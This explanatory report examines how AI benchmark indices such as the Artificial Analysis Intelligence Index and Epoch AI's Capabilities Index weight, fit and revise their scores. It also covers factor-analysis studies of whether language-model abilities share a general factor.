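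The published scores for version 5 show how far the two can diverge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced it in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, the most of any open-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained model for others to run, though Moonshot had yet to publish Kimi. Multiplying the difference in scores on each test by that test's weight gives the test's share of the 12-point gap. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

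| Evaluation | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five together | 50% | | | about 0.5 |

Components with half of the index's nominal weight account for nearly all of the gap between the two models. The models score about the same on the other half, partly because Kimi has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

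How much a test contributes to the index gap between two models depends on which models are compared. Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science differ by only 5 percentage points among the three leading models, which is less than one index point. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, is 50 percentage points, or 7.5 index points. The test dominates comparisons between the leaders and other models, but a buyer choosing among the leaders can almost ignore it.

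How a test's makers choose and score its questions also changes its influence. The index uses only 40 of CritPt v2's 70 problems. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30 every time, the difference between their scores is 1.75 times as large on the remaining 40 as on all 70. CritPt's influence on the ranking of strong models therefore grew by three quarters, although its nominal weight stayed at 10%.

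Partial credit has a similar effect. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks no rule gets credit for the share of a task's objectives it completes. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% this way in September but fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks. GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, and the best score on it is 33%. Both benchmarks have a 5% weight, but GDP.pdf can separate any two current models by at most about 1.7 index points.

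### Five versions in fourteen months

Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added two tests of *agentic* work, in which a model takes many steps with software tools instead of answering a question. The main revisions since then are listed below, with weights in the order knowledge work (called "agents" before version 5), coding, science, and general.

| Version | Category weights (%) | Tests added | Tests dropped |
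|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January 2026 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
| 4.1, June 2026 | 34, 24, 24, 18 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.2, September 2026 | 30, 20, 20, 30 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 30, 20, 20, 30 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
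| 5.0, October 2026 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |

Ten months after version 4.0, the index has the same category weights as it did then, but none of that version's ten evaluations is still in it in its original form. Over the same period, the company moved towards private tests, which made up about 20% of the weight in version 4.1, then 40%, 45% and 60% in the next three versions.

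Smaller releases changed how the company grades the tests. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) began grading answers with one newer language model instead of three older ones, and updated the banking test. Most totals moved by less than a point. The largest change, a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, was small compared with the full range of scores but larger than the gap between first and second place in version 5.

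Artificial Analysis has also changed the fixed points of its Elo scales. For GDPval-AA, a test of office work, version 4.1 set human experts at 1000, while version 4.3.2 set one DeepSeek model at 1600. The company reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same, but a score of 1000 is no longer defined as the human expert level.

### Do the weights or the tests matter more?

The French model Mistral Large 4 lets us compare the two kinds of change. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, calculated its category scores under version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. He warns against rebuilding official totals from such figures, mainly because the Elo ratings are frozen. For this model the difference is negligible, since the four scores average 26.05 and the official total is 26.0.

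Applying the category weights of earlier versions to the same four scores gives:

| Category weights | Total for Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|
| Version 5.0 (25, 25, 25, 25) | 26.0 |
| Version 4.1 (34, 24, 24, 18) | 27.2 |
| Versions 4.2 and 4.3 (30, 20, 20, 30) | 28.1 |

Weeks earlier, the preview of this model had scored 38 under version 4.3.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The total is now 12 points lower, and going back to the old weights raises it by only one or two points. No plausible weights could account for the rest. Getting back to 38 would require weighting knowledge work at 71%, general at 29%, and coding and science at zero.

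The two Mistral scores aren't for exactly the same model, since one is for the preview and the other is for an entry listed simply as Mistral Large 4. This probably doesn't explain the fall, because Mistral said it was still training the preview, so a later version should have scored higher, if anything. The calculation is also approximate because GDP.pdf moved from the general category to knowledge work in version 5.

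Other models' totals changed by very different amounts.

| Model | Earlier total | Later total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1) | 50 (version 4.3) | −10 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 (version 4.1) | 26 (version 4.3) | −16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 53 (version 4.3) | 57 (version 5.0) | +4 |
| GLM-5.3, maximum effort | 45 (version 4.3.2) | 32 (version 5.0) | −13 |

Between versions 4.3 and 5.0, the index's publisher moved half of the index's weight to new or replacement tests. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, grew from 8 points to 25. If both models' scores on the other half stayed about the same, GLM-5.3 must have scored around 26 points lower on the new tests than on the ones they replaced, and Astra about 8 points higher.

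The choice of tests has mattered several times as much as the weights in this index. Debates about an index tend to focus on weights because they are easy to see and disagree about.

### Reporting a range of ranks

Step seven of the OECD handbook asks index makers to test how far their results depend on their own choices. The test has two parts. *Uncertainty analysis* asks how much the ranking could change:

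1. List every choice that a reasonable person might have made differently, and the alternatives. For an AI index these include the weights, the limits used to normalise scores, which tests to include, the graders and the models' settings.
2. Pick one alternative for each choice at random and recalculate all the ranks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report each model's middle rank and the range that covers, say, 90% of the results.

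*Sensitivity analysis* then identifies which choices cause the changes. Its usual measure has the same form as the correlation ratio, with a model's rank in place of the index and a choice in place of the component. If fixing the weights would remove 10% of the variation in a model's rank and fixing the list of tests would remove 60%, arguing about the weights is mostly a waste of time. Varying the choices together is important because they interact. For example, changing the weights may not affect a model's rank unless the index includes a particular test.

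If each category's weight can be anything from 15% to 35%, a range that covers the weights in every version of the index since 4.0, Mistral Large 4 scores between 22.0 and 30.1. The lead at the top is more sensitive to the weights. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 on both science tests but trails it overall, 57 to 58. Based on the published scores, raising the science weight from 25% to about 35% and cutting the other weights proportionally would tie the two models. This estimate is rough because the totals are rounded and Astra's CritPt score comes from a run at less than maximum effort.

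Chance also affects the totals, because many of the tests are short. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems, Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and FrontierCode has 132. A different set of equally suitable tasks would have given somewhat different scores. For Claude Opus 5.5, the standard error this adds to the index from these three tests and HLE-Diamond could be as large as 1.3 points. Repeating each task reduces the noise within a task but not this error. Some of the error cancels out when two models take the same test, since an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Still, a one-point lead is too small to establish which model is better.

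The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, just below the 36 that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores at maximum effort. Running Opus at maximum effort costs $10.04 per task, about ten times the $0.98 it costs at low effort. If a firm runs the model at low effort to save money, the top score doesn't describe the performance it will get.

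The range of ranks depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. This ranking can look solid if only the weights vary, but absurd weights can make any ranking look arbitrary. The analysis also can't show whether any of the tests has much to do with the work a buyer needs, because every alternative draws on the same pool of tests.

### Why the tests keep changing

Artificial Analysis gives three main reasons for replacing tests, and they affect the index in different ways.

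A test reaches *saturation* when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, for this reason in version 4.1. Saturation reduces a test's effective weight but not its nominal weight. Suppose that every leading model scores 95% on a test with a 10% weight. The test adds 9.5 points to each total and has no effect on their order. If the publisher replaces it with a test on which they score from 20% to 60%, all the totals fall by 3.5 to 7.5 points, and the new test separates the models by up to 4 points. The totals fall entirely because the new test is harder, though the drop may look like a decline in the models.

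Another reason is *gaming*, in which developers train a model on a test's public questions or on material very close to them. VentureBeat notes that AI companies' marketing had long cited the three tests dropped in version 4.0, which gave the companies a motive to do well on those tests in particular. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that models' standing on Arena, a popular leaderboard, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it doubled the share of private tests in version 4.2 partly to prevent gaming.

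The individual results in version 5 don't fit well with ITHome's conclusion that the new version removed the points models had gained by optimising for public questions. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model did grow from 3 points to 12, but Kimi K3.1 Pro falls furthest behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which both have public questions. It keeps up on the half of the index that version 5 carried over, although private tests make up 70% of that half's weight. Kimi's best result, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, does come from a public test and may hide some weakness on the private ones.

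The gap has at least two possible explanations. The four evaluations that produce it are all new or rebuilt, so developers may have had less time to tune their models to them, whether or not the questions are public. Or open-weight models may really be weaker at research-level science and at writing code that a maintainer would accept. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare each model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

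Outsiders can't check private tests for mistakes. Stanford HAI reports a review that found invalid questions in widely used public benchmarks, from 2% in the maths part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. HLE-Diamond was made by cleaning up the questions in Humanity's Last Exam with help from researchers. Artificial Analysis publishes sample questions from both its private tests, but a sample can't reveal every error in the rest.

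The remaining reason is *realism*. FrontierCode tests whether a maintainer would accept a change to a program, which is closer to what a software firm cares about than a multiple-choice exam. Realistic work is harder to grade because it rarely has a single right answer. Language models now do at least part of the grading for evaluations that make up 60% of the index's weight. For some, such as HLE-Diamond, the grader only compares an answer with a known correct one, but for AA-Briefcase it judges which of two pieces of analysis is deeper. The AA-Briefcase judging panels are made up of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models also compete in the index. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models.

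### What happens to comparisons over time

These are all good reasons to change a test, but together they make it impossible to track progress by comparing the index from year to year. The top score was 73 under version 3.0 and 50 under version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. It rose to 63 by August 2026, fell to 53 in September with version 4.3, and was 58 when version 5 came out. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If scores were comparable across versions, the best model of late 2026 would be worse than the best model of 2025.

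Artificial Analysis held back updates to its index for much of 2026 to keep it stable while developers released major models, then decided in September that the field was moving too fast to wait any longer.

The company could run old models on the new tests, but this takes time and money. On 2 November, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had pages at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 of them had a version 5.0 total. He keeps the old and new scores side by side with their dates, which at least stops readers from mixing them up.

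Publishers of economic indices often chain one version to the next by measuring the same thing under both and using the difference to join the two series. That works when the difference is similar for everything the index covers, but here it varies by model. A link based on GPT-6 Astra would add 4 points to every old score, while a link based on GLM-5.3 would subtract 13.

With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale. It covers major language models released since November 2022. According to ITHome, its method draws on that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models evaluated on different tests.

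## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index put models on one scale?

Models from 2023 and 2026 have usually been tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and testers then move on to harder ones. Average scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, as the successive versions of the Artificial Analysis index show. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is along with how capable each model is, which lets the ECI compare models tested on different benchmarks.

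### From capability to an expected score

One equation gives the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that level. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a few ECI points. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

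Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The equation gives these expected scores:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ECI 140 | 39% | 24% |
| Model with ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
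| Model with ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For example, an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below ARC-AGI's difficulty. Multiplying −5.4 by the slope gives −1.134, so the predicted score is $1/(1+e^{1.134})$, or 24%. (Epoch AI's table has 25%, probably because it uses an unrounded slope.) For the last row, a score of 80% requires $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ to equal $\ln 4$, and a score of 20% requires $-\ln 4$, so the two ECIs are $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$ apart, or 2.77 divided by the slope.

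ARC-AGI is therefore much better at distinguishing between two models near 145. At 170, the expected scores are 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML leaves much room for a stronger model to score higher.

### Linking models that share no test

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. Those two scores alone don't show how far apart the models are. But a third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 22 points below the hard one's. The new model is therefore 44 points ahead of the old one.

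With so few scores, the result is sensitive to each one. If the third model had scored 5% on the hard benchmark instead of 10%, the distance would be 51 points. In practice there are many such links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is still less than a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every test.

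The index's definitions of capability and difficulty are circular. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. This isn't a problem as long as Epoch AI estimates everything together, but it doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Expected scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by ten points, or if every gap between capability and difficulty doubles while every benchmark's slope halves. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points on the scale, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

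### How Epoch AI fits the scores

As of December 2026, Epoch AI uses a Bayesian method. It starts with very wide ranges for every capability and difficulty and works out which combinations of values fit the observed scores. It doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power. The method produces thousands of complete sets of values, each of which plausibly explains all the scores together. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% *credible interval* runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

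Real scores miss the expected ones, so the fit also needs an assumption about noise. Epoch AI assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. The standard deviation around an expected score $\mu$ is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's own noise level, which Epoch AI estimates from the data. With $\sigma_b = 0.1$, scores vary by about 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, by 6 around 90% and by 2 around 99%. Where a benchmark has few scores, the estimates of its slope and noise stay closer to the typical values for other benchmarks.

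Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. For each model that qualifies, it uses all the scores, including those near 0 or 1. The rule excludes models whose scores carry little information, but it also means Epoch AI can't rate a very strong model until testers have run it on four benchmarks where it scores below 0.9.

Epoch AI rescales each set of values separately so that the two anchor models are always at 130 and 150. The anchors therefore have no uncertainty of their own, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If the benchmark scores of GPT-5, the anchor at 150, were low by chance, it would still be at 150 and the error would appear in the other models' values.

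Ho and colleagues used the same curve in their paper but fitted it more simply:

| | Original fit | Current fit |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Least squares, with a penalty on extreme values | Bayesian |
| Noise | The same for every score | Estimated for each benchmark, and smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Models included | Those with scores on at least four benchmarks | Those with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
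| Uncertainty | How far an estimate can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |
| Fixed points | The benchmark WinoGrande, with difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |

In the paper's robustness checks, using another benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates little, but dropping benchmarks at random had a larger effect. The leading models improved by an estimated 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64 across 100 random selections of benchmarks. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve.

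### Weights that nobody sets

Epoch AI says that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. The equations show how this weighting works without anyone at Epoch AI setting a percentage for each benchmark.

Take the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes as known. Each of a model's scores then points to some level of capability, and the model's estimate is roughly a weighted average of those levels. With $\mu$ again the expected score, the weights are approximately

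$$\text{original fit: } \big(\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{current fit: } \left(\frac{\alpha_b}{\sigma_b}\right)^2 \mu(1-\mu)$$

For a model with an index score of 145, ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times as steep as WeirdML's. A benchmark's weight depends on the square of its slope, so ARC-AGI counts nearly seven times as much as WeirdML under either formula if the two are equally noisy. If ARC-AGI were twice as noisy as WeirdML, it would count 1.7 times as much under the current fit.

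For a model at 160, the two fits differ on which benchmark counts more. ARC-AGI is close to saturated at that level, with an expected score of 96%, so WeirdML counts 2.6 times as much as ARC-AGI under the original fit. The current fit assumes that scores near the ceiling are less noisy and gives more weight to small differences there, so ARC-AGI still counts about 1.6 times as much as WeirdML, again assuming equal noise. A benchmark therefore has no single weight in the ECI, unlike in the Artificial Analysis index.

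Epoch AI also says that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. This is true for the strongest models, since the harder benchmarks are near their level. But difficulty alone doesn't give a benchmark more weight, and one that is far too hard for a model contributes very little to its score.

A benchmark also tends to get a steep slope and little noise if it ranks models in much the same order as most other benchmarks do. One that tests something unrelated tends to get a shallow slope or a high noise estimate, so the fit gives it little weight, even if it tests the one ability a buyer needs. The scale therefore depends heavily on what most of the benchmarks have in common, and Ho and colleagues think their collection was probably biased towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning.

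Choosing the benchmarks therefore also means choosing their weights. Standard item response theory works with answers to individual questions, but many benchmark makers don't publish those, so the ECI uses each benchmark's overall score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would then roughly double its weight. Suppose a model's scores on two equally weighted benchmarks imply capabilities of 140 and 150, giving an estimate of 145. Splitting the first benchmark lowers the estimate to 143.3, though the model has answered the same questions.

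Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out those scored with Elo ratings because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. The collection has grown from 38 benchmarks in the paper to 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* and more than fifty according to Globaia, an organisation that charts Epoch AI's data.

Weight also depends on who ran which test. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* compares the model with its rivals, but several results are missing. On a set of chess puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14% and an OpenAI model from the same autumn scored 48%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no result. If the fit includes a benchmark like this, a poor result lowers a model's ECI, while a model with no result is rated only on its other scores.

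Developers can take advantage of this by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. To test whether models do better on benchmarks that developers report publicly, Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from those benchmarks with estimates from benchmarks that no major developer had reported. Estimates from the publicly reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, or nearly three points on the ECI scale. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but three points would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

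### Why a model's score changes after its release

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can change another model's score. New benchmarks are an important source of these changes. When few models can do much of a benchmark, most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this leads the fit to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. For example, a score of 10% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 170 implies a capability of 148. If stronger models later take the test and the estimated difficulty falls to 165, the same score implies a capability of 143.

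The anchors can also stretch or shrink the whole scale. With $c$ for capability on the scale of the raw fit, the conversion is

$$\mathrm{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{c_m - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}{c_{\text{GPT-5}} - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The paper's fit put the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 1.81 and 2.65, so one raw unit was worth 23.8 ECI points. A model one unit above GPT-5 would score 173.8. If new data shrank the distance between the anchors from 0.84 to 0.80 and the model stayed one unit above GPT-5, its score would rise to 175, and the scores of models further from the anchors would change more.

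Some models' published ECI scores have changed. The paper gave GPT-4, from March 2023, a raw value of 1.60, which converts to an ECI of 125, but Globaia's more recent copy of Epoch AI's data lists it at 122. The new fitting method, new benchmarks and new scores could all have contributed. Gemini 3 Pro's score changed less, from 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153 on the page for Claude Opus 4.5.

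These shifts are small compared with the gap of about 50 points between GPT-4 and the best models of late 2026, but they matter when two models have similar scores. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported their scores as 161 and 160. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier table ran from 151.5 to 158.4. A comparison of two models should at least use scores from the same fit, since a score from an old article may differ from a current one for reasons unrelated to the models.

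### Anthropic's internal version

Epoch AI publishes the code for the index, so others can run it on their own data. Anthropic (2026) did so for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic revised the wording to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard.

The two sets of scores are not comparable, although they use the same method and similar-looking numbers. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the system card. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so the position of one group relative to the other depends on a small number of results, as in the example with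 a single linking model. If a Claude model has results on many internal tests, those tests can easily outweigh the few dozen public ones in its score. Outsiders can't check any of this without the internal results.

The first version also had the wrong anchor. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic gave the score of 130 to the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI gives that score to the June 2024 release, which has the same name. Anthropic corrected the mistake in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7.

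Ho and colleagues estimate the October release at 1.97, which is closer to GPT-5 than the June release is. With their estimates, mistakenly using the October release as the lower anchor makes one raw unit worth 29.4 ECI points instead of 23.8. Every gap between models and every year's progress then looks almost a quarter larger, but the order of the models stays the same. The effect on Anthropic's figures may have been different because Anthropic used different data.

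### Why specialised models can score low

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Suppose a model performs at an ECI level of 160 on coding benchmarks and 130 on everything else. If it is tested on two coding benchmarks and eight others, all weighted equally, its ECI will be about 136. If it is tested only on coding benchmarks, its ECI will be about 160.

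To show such differences, Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored above their general score in software engineering and below it in maths, although the maths gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

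*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) discusses an internal-only model that Anthropic called somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. The model scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the index, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress. Yet it did far better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Zvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because it built the model for a particular purpose. If he is right, the index understated the model's progress at the work it was built for.

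## Is one number enough to describe what AI models can do?

The ECI describes each model with one number, which loses less information the more closely scores on different benchmarks are correlated. If the model that is best at coding is nearly always the best at physics too, a second number would add little. Since 2023, researchers have studied these correlations with methods that psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

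### Looking for a common dimension

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists use the term *general factor* for the single statistical dimension along which such scores rise and fall together.

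*Principal component analysis* looks for shared dimensions by building weighted sums of the test scores. The first component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the variation in all the tests as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If there are $p$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

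$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.79 between them, the first component explains 81% of the variance. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation. The share also depends on the number of tests. With an average correlation of 0.5, it is 60% for five tests and 51% for forty, so shares from studies with different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable.

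*Factor analysis* extends the equation for a reflective index to several hidden traits, called factors:

$$y_i = \lambda_{i1}\eta_1 + \lambda_{i2}\eta_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

The $\lambda$s, called *loadings*, measure how strongly each factor affects a test score. Principal components mix the variance that tests share with the variance specific to each test, while factor analysis separates the two. Researchers often report the first factor's share of the *common variance*, which excludes the test-specific part.

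The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, *parallel analysis*, generates random tables of the same size as the real one, measures how large their components become by chance, and keeps only the real table's components that are larger.

### The first studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They kept three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the factors explained 82% of the variation, but with so few models the fit was poor. The factors were also correlated with each other, at between 0.22 and 0.51, and larger models scored higher on all three.

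Ilić and Gignac studied far more models because they used a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Removing near-copies and models that had left the site cut their sample from 3,862 to 591. Across 12 tests, they found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored higher on the general factor, though each further increase in size helped less. They left open whether the general factor was intelligence or something closer to school achievement.

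These models are long out of date, but the positive correlations have persisted, and researchers still disagree about how many factors it takes to describe them.

### General capability plus "Claudiness"

Epoch AI compared how 17 more recent benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and nearly as high, at 0.68, for two in different categories, such as maths and coding. The ECI's correlations with these benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

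Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second component is only borderline significant compared with random data. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tasks, such as doing office work in a simulated company and operating a computer. Its largest negative weights are on understanding videos, visual puzzles and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems.

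Epoch AI calls this second component "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI.

The second component describes what a model is good at relative to its own general level, so the negative weights don't mean that Claude models are bad at maths. Because it has to be unrelated to the first component, it must have both positive and negative weights if the first has only positive ones. Epoch AI also had to fill in each missing score using the five most similar cases, which could hide some real differences between models by making each one look more like its neighbours.

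### A deep ability or many separate ones?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. Benchmark scores would still rise together in the contingent world, because customers want models that can do many things and developers therefore pay to improve all the abilities at once.

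Suppose a developer spends a year working only on coding. In the deep world, its model also gets better at law, chemistry and tasks that nobody has thought to test, while in the contingent world it gets better only at coding. An index built from today's benchmarks would therefore be a good guide to new kinds of work in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would cover only the abilities that developers had already funded. Progress could still be broad in the contingent world if developers kept finding money and training data for every field.

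AI's history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of a text, yet they beat specialised systems on many other language tasks.

Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is further evidence, but it isn't decisive, because they might spend the money even if training in one field helped a great deal in others.

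A better test would be a new benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general component, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the sample of new tests.

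### How release dates create correlations

A simpler reason scores can rise together is that newer models are better at most things. For example, two tests might measure unrelated abilities. Among models released in the same year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. Developers improve both abilities by 10 points a year.

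If we now pool the models from four years, with yearly averages on each test of 0, 10, 20 and 30 points above the starting level, the variance is 125 between years and 25 within each year. The two tests share only the variation between years, so their correlation is $125/(125+25)$, or 0.83. With twelve such tests, the first component would account for 85% of the variation, even though the abilities they measure are unrelated.

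Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, has results for models released from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

One remedy is to predict each score from the model's release date, then analyse how much better or worse the model did than expected. This reduces the correlation to zero in the invented example, but not in real data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this method to 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so something other than a steady upward trend must also connect the scores.

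Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. Across four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the following six months and 64% after that. But the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

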